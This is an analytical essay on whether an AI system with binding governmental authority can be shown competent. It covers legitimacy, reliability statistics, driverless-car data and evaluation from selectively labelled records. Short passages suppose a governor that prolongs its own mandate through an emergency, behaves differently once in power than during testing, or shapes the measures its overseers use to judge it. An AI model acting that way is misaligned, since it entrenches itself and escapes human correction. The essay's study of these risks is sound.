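# Checking whether an AI governor is competent before it does harm, and why its rulings would be hard to trust

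## What an AI governor is, and what checking or trusting one would involve

An AI governor is an AI system whose decisions on public matters, including laws, budgets, court judgments and security, take effect as official decisions, whether or not a human signs them. A ruling is a single decision by an AI governor that binds people, such as a judgment, an order or an allocation of money. Software that chooses which airports to close is an AI governor if its choice takes effect as an order, but not if it only advises a minister.

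The term "AI governor" covers both limited systems like today's, whose work officials can usually follow, and a possible future governor far more capable than any human. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a cautious version of the future kind, which nobody has built. It would be substantially more capable than every human and every human institution across a broad range of governing tasks, but it would have authority over only one defined domain, and human institutions could suspend it, replace it or decline to renew its mandate.

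Suppose a government learns on a Friday evening that a new respiratory virus is spreading abroad, and it has to decide whether to close the country's borders.

### From advice to a final decision

How much power an AI system has over the border decision depends on what happens to its output. There are roughly four degrees of delegation:

- Advice: the system recommends closure, and the health minister weighs that against whatever else she has heard.
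- A draft that a human signs: the system writes the order and the reasons for it, and the order has no force until the minister signs.
- A binding decision open to appeal: the order takes effect at midnight, and an airline or a citizen stranded abroad can ask a court to lift it.
- A binding decision without appeal: the order takes effect at midnight, and no court or minister can change it.

An AI governor makes binding decisions, so a system that only gives advice is not one. Orders that a system drafts and a minister signs are harder to classify, because the degree of delegation depends on practice as well as law. If the minister has forty minutes to read an order and has signed the last two hundred drafts unchanged, the decision is in substance the system's, even though she legally makes it.

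Courts have tried to keep advice separate from decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consult the score, with mandatory warnings about its opacity and limitations, but not to let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks courts can maintain this distinction while the gap in ability between judge and adviser is modest, because the judge can still form her own view. It is less clear that they could maintain it with a much more capable adviser.

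Most current uses are advisory. Romania's digitalisation minister, Bogdan Dumitru, has several AI agents searching the country's legislation for flaws, but he does not let them contact the outside world or act in his name, according to Mediafax's *Ministrul Digitalizării are consilieri virtuali*. The AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR) goes further by drafting proposed awards in construction disputes, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Some uses come closer to binding decisions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders note in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that American insurers use algorithms to approve and deny treatment, even for patients on Medicare, a public health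 programme. They wrote in December 2025 that people are already governed "with" AI but will not be fully governed by it anytime soon.

Political announcements have since gone further. In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years*, 2026). By November his cabinet had approved a strategy for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), the plan is to transform half of all government sectors, services and processes within two years. Yet in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, the minister who chairs the project's national committee says agentic AI "does not replace people".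 Neither statement makes clear which decisions, if any, will bind people without an official's approval.

No government is known to have given an AI system unrestricted power to govern. Albania has an AI "minister" called Diella, but its Constitutional Court held in October 2026 that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). The limit is increasingly a matter of law and choice, because current systems can already do much of the reading, analysis and drafting that official decisions require. The British prime minister has read MPs a letter from the country's AI Security Institute, which warned that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, and he also passed on the institute's warning that the current generation of models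 could build future ones without human involvement (Lynch, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). These warnings concern what could happen and are not evidence that any existing system could run a country well.

### Competence, alignment and the right to rule

"Should we let an AI decide this?" combines separate questions about competence, alignment and legitimacy. Competence is how reliably a system's rulings achieve their intended purpose. Alignment is whether the system pursues the aims people gave it, both in office and during testing. Legitimacy is the right to rule, which a system might lack however good its rulings are.

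In the border case, a system could easily have one of these qualities without the others. It could forecast the epidemic very well but close the borders for the wrong reason, such as prolonging its own mandate through a state of emergency. That system would be competent and misaligned. Or it could pursue the intended aim, saving lives while keeping other harms tolerable, but badly misjudge how fast the virus travels. Even if a system made neither mistake, a citizen stopped at the airport could still ask who gave it the authority to keep her out.

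The philosopher David Estlund has a name for sliding from superior knowledge to a right to command: the expert/boss fallacy. Rost applies it to COMPAS. Even if the software predicted reoffending better than judges do, accuracy alone would not give it the right to decide who goes to prison. (The "even if" is generous. Later research, which Rost cites, found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information.)

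The questions are separate, but the evidence for one often depends on the answer to another. Some theories of legitimacy hold that institutions earn their authority by producing just outcomes, and on those theories a claim to rule needs evidence of competence. That evidence depends on alignment, because a test only shows how a system behaves during the test. If the system pursues something else once it has power, a high score is a poor guide to its rulings. Rost assumes that his imagined governor at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, and he concedes that his analysis of institutions would be moot otherwise. The same assumption is useful when asking about competence. A system that is trying to do what people asked can still be bad at it, so people would still need to check its competence.

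### How people check human officials

Human officials also take office without proof that they are competent. A new health minister may never have studied medicine, and a new judge may never have decided a case. One can therefore object that demanding such proof from an AI governor holds it to a standard no human meets.

The reply is strong, because societies routinely give people power on weak evidence, such as their training and past career. This is tolerable mostly because of later checks. Colleagues notice mistakes, courts overturn decisions, voters lose patience, and superiors or parliaments remove people. The comparison with an AI governor therefore depends on whether those checks would still work, and each requires something quite different from the people who carry it out.

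Among those who check decisions, colleagues and appeal courts need the most ability. One epidemiologist can find the error in another's forecast because she could have made the forecast herself. An appeal judge has to follow the lower court's reasoning well enough to say where it went wrong. Rost makes the same point about the European Commission, an unelected body with wide regulatory powers. Committees of national experts restrain it only if they can evaluate its proposals, and judicial review restrains it only if judges can tell when it has exceeded its authority. Human oversight has flaws too. Even with both checks in place, critics of the European Union argue that there is too little real political contest over what the Commission does.

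Judging a governor by its track record, or voting on it, takes less expertise. A voter does not have to understand monetary theory to notice that prices have doubled. Central banks are the best example of experts supervised by people who know less. Legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders in hearings and replace them when their terms end. But judging a track record also requires estimating how things would have gone under somebody else. Rost suspects that this comparison would fail for a vastly more capable governor. Its interventions could change conditions so much that nothing comparable remained, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people meant to judge it by.

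Training falls somewhere in between. Examiners have to know the right answers, or at least recognise them. They also rely on long experience of how people who passed similar exams did in the job, and we have no such experience with AI governors.

Dismissing an office-holder for poor performance requires someone who can judge that performance, while a fixed term ends on a set date without any such judgment. The Roman republic gave its dictators full emergency authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. A fixed term works only if the office-holder agrees to leave or can be made to, and it doesn't settle whether to make the same appointment again.

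Rost claims that these checks, which normally make up for one another's failures, would fail together. Even when a central bank's reasoning is obscure, it can still have to answer to a committee, and its leaders can still lose their jobs. But explanation, questioning and replacement all rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate the bank's performance for themselves. They would lose that ability if a governor exceeded them in every relevant respect.

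This is plausible, but partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate well enough to sustain the checks, so naturally the checks fail there. Whether overseers reach that point with a given system, and on which kinds of decision, is an open empirical question. A human arbitrator reading a draft award in a construction dispute has presumably not reached it. A minister reading a border order at midnight might be closer, even if the system is not superintelligent, because she has neither the training nor the time to evaluate the order.

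### Why the border decision is hard to check, and then hard to trust

We can check a decision against its outcome or have a judge who is able to assess it do so. On the Friday evening, the outcome of closing the borders is weeks or months away. By then, the order will have separated families and stopped trade, or the lack of one will have let the virus in. Any check made in advance therefore depends on the judge, who may be less able than the system she is judging.

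Many decisions don't have this problem because they have a ground truth, an answer known to be right independently of the system, against which people can check its output. For a simple tax bill, an official can find that answer by applying the statute to the figures. For a scan that seems to show a tumour, a biopsy can later provide it. Gokulan reports that the Emirati strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent, but doesn't say how anyone will measure this. One could count the errors in tax bills and permits, but it is much less clear what the figure would mean for a border closure.

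Waiting does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the borders stay shut for sixty days and 2,000 people die. Judging the ruling requires knowing the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the government decided differently. If open borders would have led to 20,000 deaths, the closure saved 18,000 lives. If they would have led to 2,100, it saved only a hundred while causing enormous disruption. The observed death toll is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is true. A neighbouring country that stayed open provides some evidence, but it will differ in its population density, its hospitals and the week the virus arrived.

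Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, illustrate the point with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the system in a randomised order, so that it could compare results with the previous standard of care, and it logs every case in which a doctor overrides the system. Hospital B let doctors use the system as they pleased and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to keep using the system. Srivastava and Sah's rule is to take decision D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where Conf(D | E) is the confidence that the evidence E supports for that decision, and τ(D) is a threshold, fixed beforehand, that is higher when an error would be more serious. They do not prescribe one way of calculating the confidence, so the rule is more a guide to making decisions carefully than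 a method of measurement.

The government in the example mostly cannot use Hospital A's method, because a hospital can randomise among thousands of patients, whereas a country has one set of borders and may face very few such epidemics. The government can at least keep records. Srivastava and Sah warn that organisations that do not collect the data for a counterfactual comparison at the time usually cannot recover it later. Someone should therefore write down on the Friday what the system predicts for both open and closed borders, although this will help more with the next epidemic than with this one.

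So the check depends on whether the person judging the order can assess it. With today's systems, a team of epidemiologists can go through the assumptions behind a forecast and may well find a bad one. With a far more capable governor, an epidemiologist who thinks the order is mistaken cannot tell whether she has found an error or reached the limit of her own understanding. She can still object, and people can contest the order on other grounds, such as that it breaks the law or undervalues family life. But she cannot credibly dispute whether closing the borders will work, because she has no way to show that she is right and the minister has no good reason to believe her over the system.

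It might seem that this leaves trust in the system intact, or even strengthens it, since nobody ever proves it wrong. In fact it removes the basis for trust. Warranted trust is trust that rests on evidence that would have been different had the system been incompetent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of competence after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | competent) / P(evidence | incompetent)

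Suppose the minister starts at even odds that the system is competent. If competent systems pass a certain test 95% of the time and incompetent ones 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises her confidence from 50% to about 83%. But suppose her evidence is a fluent written justification, and the system writes an equally fluent one for every ruling, sound or unsound. The justification multiplies the odds by 1, so she should stay at 50%. Similarly, the absence of successful challenges is evidence of competence only if critics could have exposed a bad ruling.

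People routinely trust experts they cannot assess, and that trust depends on other experts who can. A patient cannot tell whether her surgeon is cutting in the right place, but other surgeons can, and they can testify against a colleague who gets it wrong. If a governor were more capable than every human expert, no human expert could check it this way. Other AI systems might be able to, but then someone would have to explain why those systems deserve trust.

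## How many test decisions it takes to rule out a rare disaster

If an AI governor makes disastrous rulings only rarely, it will usually make none during a test, even one with a large number of cases. A system that makes a disastrous ruling once in every 100,000 cases, on average, has a 99% chance of making none in 1,000 test cases. By Bayes' rule, passing that test multiplies the odds that the system is safe, rather than dangerous to this degree, by only about 1.01.

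The arithmetic is the same for today's limited systems and for a governor far more capable than any human. It applies only if the test cases resemble real ones and examiners can recognise a disastrous ruling, and both conditions are doubtful.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the probability that any one ruling is disastrous. Suppose for now that rulings are independent, so that one disaster makes no other more likely. The chance of n rulings in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below some value, testers need enough cases that a system at that value would pass only 5% of the time:

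(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a disaster, testers can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower.

Suppose a government wants a system to make 10,000 rulings a year for ten years, and will accept at most a 10% chance of even one disastrous ruling in that time. Over 100,000 rulings, this requires (1 − p)^100,000 to be at least 0.9, so p can be no more than about one in a million. Showing that p is this low takes about 2.8 million test rulings without a disaster, 28 times as many rulings as the system would make in the ten years.

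The test can also fail good systems. One that only just met the government's standard would have a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need a disaster rate about 28 times lower than the standard allows. If testers allowed one disaster instead of none, they would need about 4.5 million cases to support the same bound.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. The government in the example is asking for a similar level of reliability.

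Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait ten billion hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

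If a system receives inputs slowly, computers can shorten the testing by running cases much faster than real ones arrive. Butler and Finelli accept this. They calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme standard needs only about 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little time to save. An AI governor making 10,000 rulings a year is a slow system. If each test ruling took a minute of computing, 1,000 copies could produce all 2.8 million test rulings in two days.

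Somebody would still have to mark the rulings. At an hour each, that would take one person roughly 1,600 years of full-time work, or 1,600 people a year. The testers could automate the marking, but then they would have to trust the automated marker. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the method of marking.

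Testers would presumably repair the faults they found. This helps at first, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early, but the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If engineers retrain a model after a disastrous test ruling, they have strictly speaking made a new system, and the old clean results count only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old one.

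### Starting from what one already believes

The 95% in the calculation above describes how reliably the test would catch a system that was too dangerous, not the probability that a particular system is safe. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a view of how likely each possible failure rate is before any testing.

A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Let θ be the probability that a ruling is not disastrous. After n clean tests, the updated probability density for θ is (n + 1)θ^n. Averaging θ^m over that density gives the chance that the next m rulings will also be clean:

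P(next m clean | n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than a half for large n. So a system that has passed 10,000 tests without a disaster would have only about an even chance of completing its first year of 10,000 rulings without one. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result for running time. Under their version of prior ignorance, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has exactly a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

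With a uniform prior, the government would need about 900,000 clean tests to bring the estimated chance of a disaster in ten years down to 10%. This is fewer than the earlier 2.8 million because the Bayesian calculation averages over all possible failure rates, whereas the earlier one required 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 10%.

The uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic, since it gives an average disaster rate of one in two before testing, and nobody would consider such a system for office. A more optimistic prior would reduce the number of tests needed, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants a program with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but who will test it for only 1,000. She essentially has to believe the program has that chance before she starts testing.

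Evidence about how the system was built, such as the developer's record, might justify that belief. Suppose ten earlier systems from the same company all met the required standard. If we start out knowing nothing about the company's success rate, the chance that the next system will meet the standard after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 11/12. The remaining one-in-twelve chance that it falls short is still substantial. The calculation also assumes that the new system is relevantly similar to the old ones and that somebody has established that the first ten succeeded, which raises the same problem for each of them.

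A better source would be evidence that the system contains no disastrous fault at all, which Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article calls evidence for a "probability of perfection". If the government could justifiably be 90% sure that a system had no such fault, the chance of a disaster would be at most 10% whether it made 100,000 rulings or 100 million, which would meet the government's target without any tests.

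But it is hard to see where the 90% would come from. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, but the proof is only as good as the specification, and nobody has a formal specification that rules out disastrous border closures. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often supposedly proven properties turned out to be false.

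### What driverless cars have shown

The best-known use of this calculation is for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to do that.

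A harder test is to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' death rate were 20% lower, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the cars were safer. If the death rate were only 5% lower, the distance would be 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

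Developers instead accumulated mileage in service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. This is nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the record is not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo vehicle from behind, fell, and died after another car struck him. The account does not suggest that the Waymo car was to blame, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of blame. Even if this were the only death, 271 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 1.75 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the human average. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over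 that distance, so one death is weak evidence either way. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. Waymo's own analysis of five metropolitan areas found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, cautions that the cars drove mostly on slower city streets and that the average human driver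 includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Still, the evidence that these cars have fewer ordinary crashes is good.

Perhaps, then, testers of an AI governor should also sort errors by severity and learn what they can from the common ones. This could greatly reduce the testing needed. Kalra and Paddock's requirement falls from 275 million failure-free miles for deaths to 1.6 million for reported crashes. But using minor errors to predict serious ones assumes that they have similar causes. This is plausible for cars, because a fatal crash is often an ordinary crash at higher speed. It is much less plausible for government, where a system that rarely miscalculates a tax bill might still badly misjudge an epidemic.

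Weighting errors by the harm they do can also make the test more demanding. Suppose the worst ruling would kill 10,000 people. After 10,000 clean tests, the disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean an average of three deaths per ruling. To rule this out, a government would need either many more tests or a limit on how much harm one ruling could do. Nuclear regulators have done something similar to the latter. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. Demonstrating that failure rate takes only about 30,000 clean tests.

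Another reason Waymo could gather evidence in service is that one crash usually harms only a few people, and the company can learn from it and carry on. If an AI governor's first failure were a needless war, the country could not treat it as one data point among many.

### When one model makes every decision

The calculations so far assume that rulings are independent. This is questionable even for human officials, who may have studied at the same universities and read the same guidance. But if one judge misunderstands a statute, many others will probably read it correctly, whereas if a single model decides every case in the country, its misunderstanding can affect every case under that statute.

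Robotaxis again provide an example. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities at once because it needed to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix*. No Waymo car had had an incident at a freeway construction site in Phoenix. The company had to stop the service there anyway, because the same software drives in every city. (This has an advantage, since one successful repair also reaches every car.)

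Correlated errors reduce what testers can learn from a given number of cases. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two cases, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average result is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. So n cases carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

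effective n = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 cases and a correlation ρ of 0.01, the effective number of cases is 10,000/100.99, or about 99. Adding more cases of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 100. Even 2.8 million tests without a disaster would support an upper bound of only about 3% on the disaster rate, instead of one in a million.

The formula is rough because it gives the precision of an average, which is not quite the same as the chance of missing a rare event, and because nobody knows the right value of ρ for an AI governor. But even a correlation of 0.01 would make disasters cluster. If each ruling has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, then once one disaster has happened, the chance that any other given ruling is also disastrous rises to about one in a hundred. Over 100,000 rulings, we would then expect about a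 thousand disasters.

Real errors are probably strongly correlated among similar cases and weakly correlated elsewhere, so testers can learn more by choosing varied cases. If 10,000 cases fall into 1,000 unrelated kinds, with ten cases of each kind and a correlation of 0.01 between errors of the same kind, they provide about as much information as 9,200 independent cases. But the testers would have to know which cases the system treats as similar, and those may not be the ones that look similar to a lawyer or an epidemiologist.

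Another possible remedy is to let several different models vote. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers had hoped to get extremely reliable software this way. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

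Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* finds clear evidence that using multiple versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, so voting still helps. The size of the improvement is hard to establish when failures must be very rare. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a hundred years, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. These results concern conventional programs and don't settle how often different AI models would fail together. Models trained on much the same text could plausibly share many mistakes.

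### Searching for failures

A sensible person testing an AI governor would try to break it with strange emergencies, contradictory evidence and people trying to mislead it, rather than draw millions of cases at random and wait for a failure. This approach might seem to be missing from the argument so far.

Searching for dangerous cases can be far more efficient. Suppose that disasters can happen only in emergencies, and that emergencies make up one case in a thousand. Testers can then ignore the other 999. To keep the overall disaster rate at one in a million, the system needs a rate of about one in a thousand within emergencies. About 2,800 clean tests would demonstrate that, a thousandth of the number needed without the search. If the search finds a disastrous ruling, the testers know that the system can make one, however many tests they have run.

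The saving depends on knowing where disasters can happen. Engineers often know this about physical structures. If a bridge holds twice its normal load, it will very probably hold the normal load too. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no such scale of stress, because failures come from particular combinations of events that are not obvious. A system might handle every simulated pandemic well and then fail on a routine-looking order about water standards. If a search finds no disasters, it is hard to say how much more confident to be in the system's safety, because no one knows what share of the possible disasters the search would have found.

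Safety standards have not resolved this difficulty. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's most demanding level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Yet the standard also acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

### No human ruler has passed such a test

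No minister or judge has ever met this standard either. One could argue that an AI governor only needs to be better than the fallible person who would otherwise do the job.

In principle this is right. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about surgery, where human error is common enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe cases where accepting a smaller risk in the short term leads to larger gains later.

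How much easier this makes the test depends on how often humans fail. If officials make a certain serious mistake in one case in a hundred, about 300 tests without that mistake would show that a system makes it less often. That is feasible, and it may be the right standard for many routine decisions. But if officials make disastrous rulings only once in a million cases, and the system makes them 20% less often, many more tests are needed. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 124 million rulings, compared with 2.8 million in the original example. The calculation also requires the human rate of disastrous rulings, which nobody knows with any precision.

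The comparison also has to include whether failures are spread out or clustered. A thousand officials who each make an occasional independent mistake could have the same average error rate as one model that makes no mistakes for years and then makes a thousand in a week. The country might recover from the scattered mistakes but not from the cluster.

A government could still decide to take the risk, especially if its current officials were performing badly. Littlewood and Strigini suggest something similar when they say that some systems could face less stringent requirements when they first enter service. They add that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should defend it by overstating what the technical evidence can prove.

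## Why results on past or simulated cases may not carry over to office

Test rulings are evidence of how a system will do in office only if the test cases resemble the ones it will face there. Old government files are the obvious source of realistic cases, and a large country has millions of them. In a backtest, testers give a system the facts of past cases, let it decide them, and compare its choices with what they know of the outcomes. Backtests are cheap and harm nobody.

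Investors test their strategies on old share prices in the same way. This works fairly well for a small investor, because her trades would barely have changed the price. But when a court jails a defendant or a government closes a border, the decision changes the outcome that is later recorded.

### Past cases show the result of only one choice

The standard example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail. If she jails him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes such data as selectively labelled. A label is a recorded outcome, and whether a case has one depends on the judge's decision, which testers want to compare with an algorithm's.

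This can leave a wide range of possible results. Say judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those 600 (20%) fail to return. An algorithm would also have released 600, but 200 of them are people whom the judges jailed. Of the 400 whom both would have released, 60 failed to return. Nobody knows what the other 200 would have done, so between 60 and 260 of the algorithm's 600 (10% to 43%) would have failed to return, which is anywhere from half the judges' rate to more than double it.

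The algorithm beats the judges only if fewer than 60 of the 200 jailed defendants would have failed to return. This is far from certain, because the judges presumably had reasons for jailing them. A careless tester would score only the 400 cases with known outcomes, find a failure rate of 15%, and conclude that the algorithm beats the judges without knowing whether this condition is met.

Another shortcut is to count how often the algorithm agrees with the judge, but an algorithm that copied every decision, mistakes included, would score 100%. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that when the outcome is missing, testers can compare an automated prediction only with the human decision, not with the defendant's actual risk. Statistical methods can fill in the missing outcomes, but they all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

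Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80 of his. The testers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. That leaves 80 releases with known outcomes, which the testers can compare with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. The comparison is fair even if the judges noticed things in court that aren't in the file.

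Random assignment has made backtests on real cases informative despite selective labels. In New York City, an algorithm that jailed as many defendants as the judges did could have reduced crime by between 14.4% and 24.7%. The lower figure rests on a worst-case assumption, roughly that every defendant the judges jailed would have committed a crime if released. The methods are still improving. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with more rigorous ways of estimating a system's performance from selectively labeled data, which they demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

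These methods need many similar cases and officials who decide them differently. Courts, tax offices and benefit agencies have both, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that selective labels are common well beyond criminal justice. But contraction cannot evaluate the release of someone whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed. It also cannot evaluate a decision about whether to close the borders during an epidemic, because epidemics are not randomly assigned to lenient and strict cabinets.

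### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

A more general method is off-policy evaluation. Testers reweight past decisions so that, taken together, they resemble the ones the new system would have made. The simplest estimate of how well the system would have done is

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

The sum runs over n past cases. In each case, x is the information on file, a is the option that officials chose, and r is a score for the outcome. μ(a|x) is the probability that officials would choose that option given x, and π(a|x) is the probability that the AI system would. If the system is more likely to choose an option than officials were, the cases in which they chose it get more weight.

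Suppose the AI system would choose the same option in 1,000 past cases that look alike on paper. Then π is 1 for that option and 0 for any other. If officials chose that option in only 20 of the cases, μ for it is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Each of those 20 cases gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the other 980 get a weight of zero.

Only 20 of the testers' 1,000 files are therefore useful. If things turned out well in 16 of the 20, the estimated success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The sample is even less informative about rare disasters, because 20 cases without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a disaster rate above about 14%.

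If officials never chose the AI's preferred option, μ is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero. The archive has no information about what that option leads to, so no statistical method can fix the problem. Statisticians use the term overlap for the condition that every option the new system might choose had some real chance of being chosen before. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only if strict overlap holds and the missing outcomes are missing at random, given the information on file. When officials may have acted on information outside the file, it gives only a range of possible values, and only for certain ways of scoring errors.

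Overlap often fails for ordinary reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, mention that the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail, so a court never observes what they would do if released. They suggest filling part of the gap with the experts' own knowledge, since experienced judges who consistently treat a kind of case the same way may be right about it. This is reasonable for building a tool that helps judges. It is much less useful for finding out whether an AI governor is better than human officials, because it assumes that the officials are right in the cases where the AI would overrule them.

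So backtests are most informative about a system that mostly does what officials already did. If a tax system occasionally picks the less common of two established treatments, the past record will contain plenty of precedents. A governor far more capable than any human would presumably be valuable because it found options nobody had tried, and for those options μ is zero.

Even the 20 useful cases may mislead. Perhaps judges released 20 defendants with bad records because a reliable relative came to court and promised to bring them back, but the files don't mention the relative. If 18 of the 20 return, releasing people with such records looks safe, but an algorithm that released all 1,000 would mostly be releasing people without such a relative. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring private information of this kind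 leads to misleading evaluations. The archive also records each judge's decision but not μ, the probability that she would make it, so testers have to estimate μ from the same incomplete files.

Officials could fix part of this for the future by choosing at random in close cases and writing down the odds. A tax office can do this when it picks returns to audit, but nobody should do it when deciding whether to start a war.

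Many of the most important decisions also come in series. During an epidemic, for example, a government decides whether to close the borders, then whether to close schools, when to reopen them and whom to vaccinate first. The weight for a series is the product of the ratios for each decision. If there are ten decisions, and officials had an even chance of making the system's choice at each one, only about one past epidemic in 1,024 would have followed the system's plan throughout, and no country has records of anything like that many epidemics.

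The formula also assumes that the outcome of each case depends only on the decision in that case. A government that rescues one failing bank may prevent a panic. But if an AI governor rescued every failing bank, bankers would learn to expect it and take bigger risks, and the next crisis would be unlike any in the archive. The same could happen on a smaller scale in bail courts, as defence lawyers learned which facts a system responded to.

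### When a model may already know how the story ended

The methods above assume that the system decides each past case without information about what happened next. That assumption is safe for a simple statistical formula, but a language model's training data may include the outcome, a problem known as leakage.

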